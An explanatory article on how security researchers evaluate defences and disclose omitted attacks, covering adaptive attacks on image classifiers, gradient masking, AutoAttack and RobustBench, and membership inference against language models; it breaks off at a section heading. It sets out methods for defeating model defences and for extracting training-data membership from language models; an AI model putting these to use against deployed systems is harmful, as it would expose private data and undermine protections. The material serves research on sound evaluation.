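# Leaving out the strongest attack: when security researchers may do it, and what they should disclose

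## What an attack that was not run leaves unknown

Computer security researchers judge a defense by attacking it. Someone who proposes a new spam filter, a new way of storing passwords or a training method that makes an image classifier harder to fool runs known attacks against it and publishes how often they succeed. Someone who proposes a new attack compares it with older ones. Both have to decide which attacks and rival methods to include, and they often leave out the strongest because it costs too much to run, has no working code or needs access they lack. Researchers in every branch of the field, from image recognition to encryption, have to ask what such a paper still establishes and what its authors should tell readers about the omission.

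Here, an *attack* is any procedure for making a system fail in a way its owner wants to prevent, and a *defence* is anything meant to stop an attack. A *baseline* is an existing attack, defence or tool that authors compare a new one against. An *omitted baseline* is a relevant baseline that they do not run, whether or not they say so.

Sold Secure, whose ratings insurers often ask for, does not require pedal-cycle locks to resist an angle grinder, even for its top "Diamond" grade. Its *Powered Cycle Ratings Explained* lists grinders among the tools for the Diamond grade for motorcycles and e-bikes, and puts pedal-cycle Diamond level with the grade below that. A pedal-cycle rating therefore gives a buyer some idea of how well a lock resists bolt croppers, but not of how well it resists a grinder. Because of this gap, Kesteven took a grinder to six locks for *Group test*, in the winter 2025–26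 issue of the British magazine *Cycle*. He allowed himself five minutes per lock and as many cutting discs as he needed. This was his *attack budget*, meaning the computing time, queries, money or human hours that a tester gives to an attack. He got through one side of one lock in 66 seconds of cutting, and was about a tenth of the way through another when he stopped.

### Threat models and adaptive attacks

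No system withstands every attacker, so a claim of security needs a stated one. A *threat model* sets out the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. Much of the exact reasoning about missing attacks comes from research on such examples.

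Security researchers base their assumptions about what an attacker knows on a rule from military cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the design falls into enemy hands, so long as the key stays secret. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender may keep a small secret but may not rely on a hidden design. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for the secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A single fixed random vector added to every output of a model fails the second condition, since the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

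An attacker who knows how a defence works will use that knowledge. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with full knowledge of the target defence. A *static attack set* is the opposite extreme, a fixed list of attack inputs that testers reuse unchanged against each new defence. Much work falls between the two. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that researchers commonly tested their own defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering how the new defence called for a different attack.

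The *strongest known attack* is the published attack that does the most damage under the stated threat model at the time of writing. Carlini and colleagues warn that every attack makes assumptions about the model under test, so the best attack against one model may do much worse against another. Researchers who ran last year's strongest attack may therefore still have left out the strongest one against the model they tested.

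### One success and any number of failures

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described the prevention of all unauthorised use as a negative requirement. They wrote that it is hard to prove a system meets this requirement, because one would have to show that one had anticipated every possible threat. Herley similarly argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that an observer who sees a system fail can declare it insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. He mentions a six-letter lowercase password that he had used at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This does not show that the password is safe, since perhaps nobody has tried it yet.

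Testing has the same asymmetry. One successful attack within the threat model refutes the claim that the defence stops all such attacks, but a failed attack shows only that this attack failed with these settings and this budget. The defence may be sound, or the attack may have suited it badly, or the tester may have stopped too early. The tester may also have made a mistake in applying the attack, which Carlini and colleagues say happens very often. For example, the lock that Kesteven cut in 66 seconds had worn out the cutting disc without taking any damage in some other tests that he had seen, and he suspected that the result depended on the disc.

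Random trials are a poor substitute for an attack that was not run. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of telling the two apart, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for the failing case. This is why testers use attacks, and why the quality of the attack matters so much.

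A failed attack is some evidence that the defence is strong, and the evidence is better the more likely the attack was to beat a weak defence. The tester learns very little from an attack that would also have failed against most weak defences. The number of failed attacks is a poor measure of the evidence, because ten near-copies of one attack are likely to fail together.

Herley also concludes that lists of recommended protective measures only grow, because new information can always justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. Evaluations of defences risk a similar problem. If no finite number of failed attacks proves a defence secure, then although authors have to stop somewhere, a critic can always ask for one more attack.

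### Counting input by input

Most evaluations report a percentage. For an image classifier, this is usually *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within a set limit. The *attack success rate* instead measures how often an attack achieves its goal, as a share of attempts or of targets.

There is a right and a wrong way to combine several attacks. In this example, a model correctly classifies all ten test images when they are not attacked. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 3, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6. In the table, 1 means the model still classifies the image correctly under that attack, and 0 means it does not.

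| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Authors who ran only attack A would report 70% accuracy. Those who ran only B would report 60%, as would those who ran both but quoted only the more damaging result. But an attacker who has both can use whichever works on each image. He breaks six of the ten images, so the correct figure is 40%.

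In symbols, let S be the set of attacks that the authors ran, n the number of test inputs, and c(a, x) equal to 1 if the model is still right on input x after attack a and 0 if it is not. The per-example worst-case measure is

R(S) = (1/n) · Σₓ min { c(a, x) : a in S }.

The per-example measure takes the worst result that any attack achieved on each input, then averages over the inputs. Averaging each attack's results first and then taking the lowest average gives the 60%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named the better, per-example procedure "attack bundling" and showed how much the other can overstate robustness. Suppose there are as many attacks as inputs and each attack breaks a different single input. With ten of each, every attack on its own leaves robust accuracy at 90%, while the ten together bring it to zero. With a thousand of each, the single-attack figure rises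 to 99.9%, but the true figure is still zero. Carlini and colleagues also recommend the per-example measure, but note that in practice the lowest single-attack average is often very close to it.

In the formula, adding an attack to S can lower the figure or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it, because each minimum is then taken over one more number. In the ten-image test, adding an attack C that breaks images 2 and 5 would leave the figure at 40%. If C also broke image 8, the figure would fall to 30%.

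True robustness on these inputs is what R would be if S held every attack that the threat model permits. The attacks that anyone has run are a subset of those, so the measured figure is an *upper bound*, equal to or higher than the true one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that checking whether a model keeps its answer under every permitted change to an image is in general computationally intractable, so researchers settle for a bound and tighten it with stronger attacks, which tend to need more computation. For some models, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they exist, but most work only on models built for the purpose, and a proof typically covers only a specific set of inputs.

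Readers cannot tell from the figure alone how loose the bound is. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that, on one classifier of handwritten digits, a new attack gave an upper bound more than 22% below that of a standard attack with a large budget. On other models, extra attacks barely change the bound.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, try to measure this looseness. They run a large pool of attacks and record, for each image, the smallest change that fools the model. They then test how close a selection of attacks comes to that combined result with fewer queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model. For one common way of measuring the size of a change, a selection with 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind a widely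 used ranking, on 12 of 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For another, it did so on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. The results therefore depend on both how many queries testers use and how they use them. But the score compares a selection only with the pool, so it can't reflect an attack that nobody put there, however much damage that attack would have done.

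The per-example measure assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on an input and use the best one. Goodfellow lists cases where he may not be able to. A service may ban accounts that probe it, a defence with random behaviour may respond differently the second time, or the attacker may see the input too late to try much. An attacker with his own copy of the model can test attacks privately and avoid the ban. If he really has only one attempt, the measure can make the defence look worse than it would be in use.

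### Which way the error runs

When a paper proposes a defence, leaving out an attack can only favour the authors, because running the attack would either lower the reported robustness figure or leave it unchanged.

Comparisons between defences are even more likely to mislead. If one defence scores 70% and another 60%, but the testers attacked the first less thoroughly, the ranking could be wrong. Both scores are upper bounds, and the true values could be 40% and 55%. Carlini and colleagues make a related criticism of papers that find one defence better under attack X and another better under attack Y. They recommend comparing the defences by their worst result on each input, under the same threat model.

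A new attack or tool can look better than it is when researchers leave a strong competitor out of the comparison. Suppose a new program for finding software flaws finds 30 in a test where an older program finds 20, but a third program, which the researchers did not run, would have found 35. The new program did find 30 flaws, but it did not improve on existing tools. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists evaluation with few or no baselines among the common pitfalls of the field, partly because simple methods get left out. A needlessly complex learning system takes longer to run and has more places to attack, and without a simple method for comparison, readers can't tell that the added complexity brought no improvement.

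Some papers measure a risk without proposing a defense, and a weak attack can make a real risk look absent. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a model trained on its patients' records reveals who was among them. Researchers test this with *membership inference*, an attack that tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data. If their attack does no better than chance, a stronger one might still have identified the patients, but readers may conclude that the model leaks nothing. A weak attack can mislead readers in this way even when the researchers have no product to defend.

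### Why authors leave attacks out

Authors give, or could give, a fairly short list of reasons:

- Cost: the attack needs more computing time, queries, money or skilled labour than the authors have. Carlini and colleagues mention attacks that need over 100,000 queries.
- No working code: the original authors released none, or it no longer runs. In one earlier study that Carlini and colleagues cite, rebuilding published defences took five times as long as attacking them.
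- No access: the attack needs a model's internal parameters, private data or a commercial product that the authors cannot get.
- Outside the threat model: the attack uses powers that the defence never claimed to resist. If the authors claim to withstand changes up to a certain size, a success with larger changes does not refute them.
- Too recent: the attack appeared when the experiments were finished or nearly so.
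- Unsafe or unlawful to run: the test would harm people, expose private records or break into a system whose owner has not agreed.

Authors often replace the missing attack with a *substitute attack*, a less demanding attack or an estimate that they hope will give a similar result. The only way to find out whether it does is for somebody to run the original attack at least once.

An omission made for any of these reasons can be disclosed or silent. It is *disclosed* when the authors name the attack or rival they did not run, preferably with the reason, and *silent* when the paper gives no sign that anything is missing. Kesteven disclosed that he had hoped to include a lock from a sixth maker, which did not arrive in time, and that he had approached two further brands whose new designs would not be on sale until spring. Readers of his test therefore know which locks it does not rank and when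 to look again.

When a paper omits an attack without explanation, readers cannot tell why. The authors may not have known of the attack, may have judged it irrelevant, may have tried it and failed to make it work, or may have run it and disliked the result. Even careful papers leave out failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers which break a defence typically show only the final, successful attack. The next team to test a similar defence then cannot know which attacks someone has already tried.

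## Image classifiers: defences tested with weak attacks

Since 2017, researchers have broken dozens of published defences for image classifiers. The original tests of these defences had often used attacks too weak to reveal their flaws. The field's current rules for testing defences grew out of these failures.

### One step, many steps and masked gradients

An image classifier scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. A *loss function* turns the scores into a single number, which is larger when the model gives the correct label a lower probability. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the *gradient* of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall with a slight change to each pixel. The gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

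The Fast Gradient Sign attack does this once. If x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel, the attacked image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attack moves every pixel up or down by the full ε. A common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 increments between black and full brightness. The attack takes very little compute, but it relies on the gradient at the original image still pointing in a useful direction at the far end of the step. Carlini and colleagues point out that its inventors meant it to demonstrate a property of neural networks, not to be a strong test of a defence.

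Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Proj cuts any pixel change that exceeds the limit back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit.

Both attacks fail under *gradient masking*, which means that a model's gradients vanish or mislead although adversarial examples still exist close to the image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains one cause. If a model gives three labels the scores 2, 0 and −1, the first label has a probability of about 84%, and an attacker can calculate a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 keeps them in the same order on every image, so the new model makes the same decisions and is just as easy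 to fool. But the first label's probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

Training can also mask gradients. In *adversarial training*, developers train a model on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. If they use only a weak one-step attack, the model may learn to make the gradient point the wrong way near each image without changing anything farther away (Carlini, 2018, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*). It then resists the one-step attack almost perfectly but is still easy to fool in other ways.

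### From old attacks to a checklist

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues date the turning point to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and broke seven that relied on masked gradients.

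Carlini used a toy cipher to explain why withstanding old attacks is not enough. Rotating each letter 13 places along the alphabet is insecure because anyone can rotate the letters back. A designer could switch to 14 places and truthfully say that the known attack no longer works, but an attacker would only have to change one number. Carlini also objected to what he called the most common comparison in the literature, in which authors test their own defence on old attacks and compare its score with a rival defence's score on attacks designed to break that rival.

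In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into a checklist, basing each item on several broken evaluations they knew of. Five of the items concern missing attacks.

Authors should concentrate on the strongest attacks for their threat model and defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a many-step attack such as PGD and then adapting it to the defence. They reject Fast Gradient Sign as the only test, and they warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack. Adding a near-copy of PGD, such as the Basic Iterative Method, also helps little, because that method is almost the same as PGD without the random start.

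Authors should check that an attack has *converged*, meaning that more steps no longer help. A simple test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. On common image sets, attacks that use gradients generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Authors who stop PGD after 20 steps may therefore have left out a stronger attack, even though PGD appears in their results.

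Researchers should also try at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only the model's final label. These attacks are slower and should normally succeed less often than PGD, which has more information. If they succeed more often, the model is probably masking its gradients. Researchers who leave these attacks out lose one of the best checks for masking.

Authors should report all of an attack's settings, such as the number and size of its steps, and how they chose them. Different settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude, so readers can tell little about an attack's strength from its name alone.

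Finally, authors who deliberately depart from the advice on the most severe flaws "may wish to justify" doing so. This mild suggestion is the closest the checklist comes to a rule on disclosure, because no item covers naming relevant attacks that authors did not run.

Carlini and colleagues say the items on their list are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, whereas adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences then known, did not satisfy them all. They ask readers not to use the list mechanically to decide whether an evaluation is good enough. A reviewer can reasonably ask the authors about an unmet item, but an unmet item alone doesn't justify rejecting the paper.

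### Thirteen defences re-examined

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether these better-tested defences were robust.

The researchers chose thirteen defences recently accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a clear idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, the researchers took only one. They reported on every defence they chose and got past all thirteen, substantially reducing the accuracy originally claimed. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Because the sample was not random, we cannot infer what share of all defences would fail. But the results show that acceptance at a leading conference is weak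 evidence that a defence works, even when its authors have tested it with an adaptive attack.

The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All left out whole classes of attack. This defence sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero. The outputs then jump when the image changes slightly, which destroys the gradient by design. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The evaluation used gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and a *transfer attack*, which makes adversarial examples for a separate model and tries them on the defended one. The authors considered the transfer attack the strongest possible without gradients from the defended model.

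Tramèr and colleagues disagreed. They were most concerned that nobody had run attacks that query the defended model directly. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so using one as a substitute could hardly have disproved a claim of 50% accuracy. Their own attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0.16%, but it needed a lot of computation, about two million gradient calculations per image.

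Another defence was tested with an adaptive attack in its original paper, but that attack combined existing methods. The defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's scores change in an unusual way. This makes PGD easy to detect, because PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong label. The paper's attack combined PGD with a standard technique for coping with randomness, which did not fix the abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores of the attacked image match those of an ordinary image from another class. After they made a further adjustment for the noise, the detector caught none of their attacks, whereas the original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

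Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the fault was "methodological rather than technical". They built all their attacks from well-known tools, and these attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The defences' designers could not have argued that the necessary tools did not exist. They had not worked out how their own defences were likely to fail, a step that Tramèr and colleagues believe nobody can automate.

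### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein nevertheless automated as much of the testing as they could. They had seen authors try to follow the 2019 guidelines and still evaluate their defences badly, and they blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss.
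- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at up to nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. The second loss deals with the scaling problem described above. In its basic form it is

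−(score of the correct label − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 2, 0 and −1 with the first label correct, this gives −2/3. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/300, the same value, so scaling up the scores does not mask the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

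AutoAttack became the basis for a public ranking, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. The organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves instead of relying on reported figures. A separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for each model, and AutoAttack flags its own results when they may be unreliable. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly because future defences might otherwise overfit to AutoAttack.

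RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These defences often make the standard attacks fail without making the model any safer. Croce and colleagues preferred reliable figures to a ranking open to everyone, and they accept that this may bias the ranking. Researchers who propose such a defence therefore can't rely on AutoAttack and have to design their own attacks.

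The ranking also covers only a narrow set of threats, mainly small changes to pixels. Croce and colleagues consider resistance to these necessary but not sufficient for a model to be robust.

### Who should pay for the missing test

In the 2018 re-evaluation mentioned earlier, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Working code would have saved them about five-sixths of the combined time.

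Researchers who propose a defence can provide its code with the least effort, because they already have it. If they release it, no later team has to reimplement the defence. Carlini and colleagues ask them to publish the code, the trained model behind the reported results and a one-line script that runs the defence. Releasing code had become much more common by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they studied, either publicly or on request.

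Authors should also do much of the work of attacking their own defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues studied defences for graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. They reviewed 49 defences, attacked seven, and found that most of the seven were little or no better than an undefended model. They argue that authors who propose a defence "must put in reasonable effort to break it". Their first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another, and even three days is not much to ask of someone who has developed a new defence.

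Authors want their defence to survive, and Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers easily fool themselves. Outsiders have less reason to stop an attack early, but too few of them test published defences. In 2019 there was about one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers that proposed a defence. RobustML, an earlier website, depended entirely on outside evaluations and received too few to give a full picture of the field. It makes sense for authors to provide the code and seriously try to break their own defence, and for outsiders to check the most important claims.

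Reviewers could save the outsiders some of this work. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a paper, accepted at a leading security conference, that claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, so with ten digits to choose from, no model can get more than about 10% right. The 2019 checklist includes a test for such impossible results. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to zero. The authors then added a component that the paper had not mentioned, and he broke that version by changing one line too. He wrote to them six times over six weeks to ask about a further fix. When the new code arrived, he broke it by disabling a single line.

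The work of rebuilding a rival defence can also be a fair reason for authors to leave it out of a comparison, but it does not excuse quoting the defence's original score after someone has disproved it. Carlini and colleagues say that if a later attack has reduced a defence's score from 99% to 80%, authors should report 80%.

### Testing the attack instead of the defence

Authors who use a substitute attack need some way to tell whether it is strong enough. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant an adversarial example in the model and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they do the following:

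1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Make random variations of the image, some well within the permitted change and some exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the variations well within the limit and another to those at the limit.
4. Run the original attack on this new network, starting from the unaltered image.

The variations at the limit are adversarial examples by construction. If the attack often fails to find any, it is too weak to support a claim that the original model has none. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images to pass. They also run a random search with about as many queries, because a test that random guessing can pass doesn't show whether the attack is strong.

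Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. In one of these, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. That evaluation had left part of the network free to change during the attack. Once Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

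Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, a sound attack pushed the model away from its predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot reveal this error because the new network starts with no mistakes. In the other, the test was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Later attacks broke four defences but still failed the test. A failed test therefore means a stronger attack probably exists, but one may exist even after a pass. The method also needs adapting for models with an unusual final layer.

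Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for signs of trouble while an attack runs. They list six ways in which gradient attacks fail, each with a warning sign:

- The model has a part with no usable gradient, so the calculation returns zero or an error.
- The gradient is too noisy to follow, so the loss changes sharply between almost identical images.
- The program discards a success, because it returns the last image it tried even though an earlier one had fooled the model.
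- The attack stops too early, while the loss is still improving.
- The attack ignores part of the defence, so it fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one.
- The attack gets stuck, and fails even with no limit on how far it may change the image.

The versions of PGD in four widely used software libraries had an error that could discard successful attacks. Several fixes for weak attacks are simple, such as running more steps, but adapting an attack to the whole defence still requires human judgement.

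Pintor and colleagues then fixed the evaluations of seven defences. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images, with the two forms of Auto-PGD run separately for comparison.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
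| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

For four of the seven defences, the better form of Auto-PGD did about as well as the repaired attack. For the other three, k-Winners-Take-All, random transformations and JPEG compression, it left accuracy much too high. The RobustBench rules would exclude the random and JPEG defences, but k-Winners-Take-All seems to satisfy all three of the rules' conditions. The full AutoAttack might have done better, since it adds two more attacks and a warning flag.

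The same two attacks also got stuck on some images for six more recent defences, five of them from RobustBench. Pintor and colleagues infer that the published figures may be unreliable, though they did not show how far a better attack would lower them. They add that an evaluation with no warning signs may still have missed a stronger attack.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. RobustBench ranks only defended models, so readers can't see how much a defence lowers accuracy on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison.

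Some researchers now treat AutoAttack as a way of meeting the 2019 recommendations. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. AutoAttack does address those points, but the 2019 paper also calls for attacks designed against the particular defence, which a program with fixed settings can't supply. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also relies on AutoAttack for a reliable assessment. It studies activation functions, the simple functions applied inside each layer of a network. AutoAttack may well be adequate for smooth functions, but k-Winners-Take-All was also a change of activation function, and Auto-PGD alone greatly overstated its robustness.

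*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks by how well and how efficiently they find a model's weaknesses. The ranking is kept up to date and helps researchers choose a better starting point than whichever version of PGD their software includes. They still have to adapt the attack to the defence they are testing, a step that many researchers skipped again when they began to defend language models.

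## Membership inference on language models: a strong attack skipped for its cost, then run

One of the strongest known ways to find out whether a language model was trained on a particular text is to train many similar models, some with that text and some without. Few researchers can afford this, so for years most of them used cheaper attacks. These often did no better than guessing, and nobody could say whether the models leaked very little or the attacks were too weak. The answer matters for privacy, copyright and checking whether a model has trained on test questions. In 2025 a group from Google DeepMind and five other institutions ran the expensive attack on models with up to a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

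### The likelihood ratio attack

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. It treats membership as a choice between two hypotheses, that the target model trained with the record or that it trained without it. The attacker learns how models behave in each case by training some, which are called *reference models* or shadow models. Against a language model, the attack goes as follows:

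1. Collect a large pool of texts similar to the target's training data.
2. Train many reference models with the target's design and settings, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models then train on any given text.
3. Measure every reference model's loss on the text in question. The loss is low when a model gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next.
4. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text, and another to the losses of those that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
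5. Measure the target's loss on the text, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
6. Call the text a member if the result exceeds a chosen threshold.

In symbols, if ℓ is the target's loss on text x, the score is

Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ).

Suppose reference models that were trained on an obscure medical note have an average loss of 2.9 on it, those that weren't average 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.85, the ratio is about 2.7, which favours membership. For a piece of standard legal wording, the averages might be 1.4 and 1.5 with the same spread. If the target's loss on it is 1.55, the ratio is about 0.37, which counts against membership. An attacker who treated low-loss texts as members would rank these two the wrong way round, because the legal wording is easy to predict whether or not the model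 trained on it.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the true likelihood ratio identifies at least as many members as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the target's behaviour to a single number and assumes that the losses follow a bell curve. The lemma therefore does not show that LiRA is the best possible attack.

The procedure above is the *online* version. The *offline* version uses less compute. It trains only models that have not seen the text, and measures how unusual the target's loss would be among theirs.

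Researchers evaluate such attacks with two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the attack flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

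AUC is an average over all thresholds, so it can hide how well an attack works at low false positive rates, which is what matters to someone who wants to accuse a model's owner of using a particular text. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tests several attacks on classifiers of small photographs. A simple loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.56 for offline LiRA. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack identified about 0.1% of members, the same as guessing, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

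### What it would have cost

Training a language model takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, where a token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from a simple count. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. This is a rule of thumb that ignores some smaller costs.

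Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used 128 reference models for each attack. Their largest models had about a billion parameters and trained on about 20 billion tokens, so a full set cost about

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 128 ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations.

They followed a widely used scaling law that recommends 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would then need 1.4 trillion tokens, and a set of 128 would cost about

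6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) × 128 ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second set takes 4,900 times as much computation as the first, because the model and its training data are each 70 times larger. A thousand processors, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the first set in about eleven hours and the second in about six years.

An attacker can use one set of reference models for every text in the pool, so checking a million texts takes little more compute than checking one. But running the online version on a text from outside the pool requires training new models.

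*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) points out that LiRA assumes detailed knowledge of the target's design and training settings. LiRA also needs data like the target's. When a developer publishes neither, outsiders cannot run the attack properly, even if they can afford the computation.

According to Hayes and colleagues, earlier researchers made one of two compromises. Some ran strong attacks on small models trained on fewer than 100,000 texts, and those results don't carry over reliably to modern language models. Others attacked large models without training any reference models.

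### What the cheap attacks found

An attack that uses little compute needs another way to correct for texts that are easy to predict. One method divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after ordinary file compression. Another compares the loss with the losses on slightly altered copies, and a third uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

In careful tests, these attacks often barely beat guessing. Some papers nevertheless reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they typically took members from before the model's training cut-off date and non-members from after it, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer writing. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a check in which classifiers that never used the target model outperformed the published attacks on several such test sets.

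To find out whether the poor results were due to the models or the attacks, someone had to run a strong attack on a realistically trained model, using members and non-members from the same source.

### Four thousand reference models

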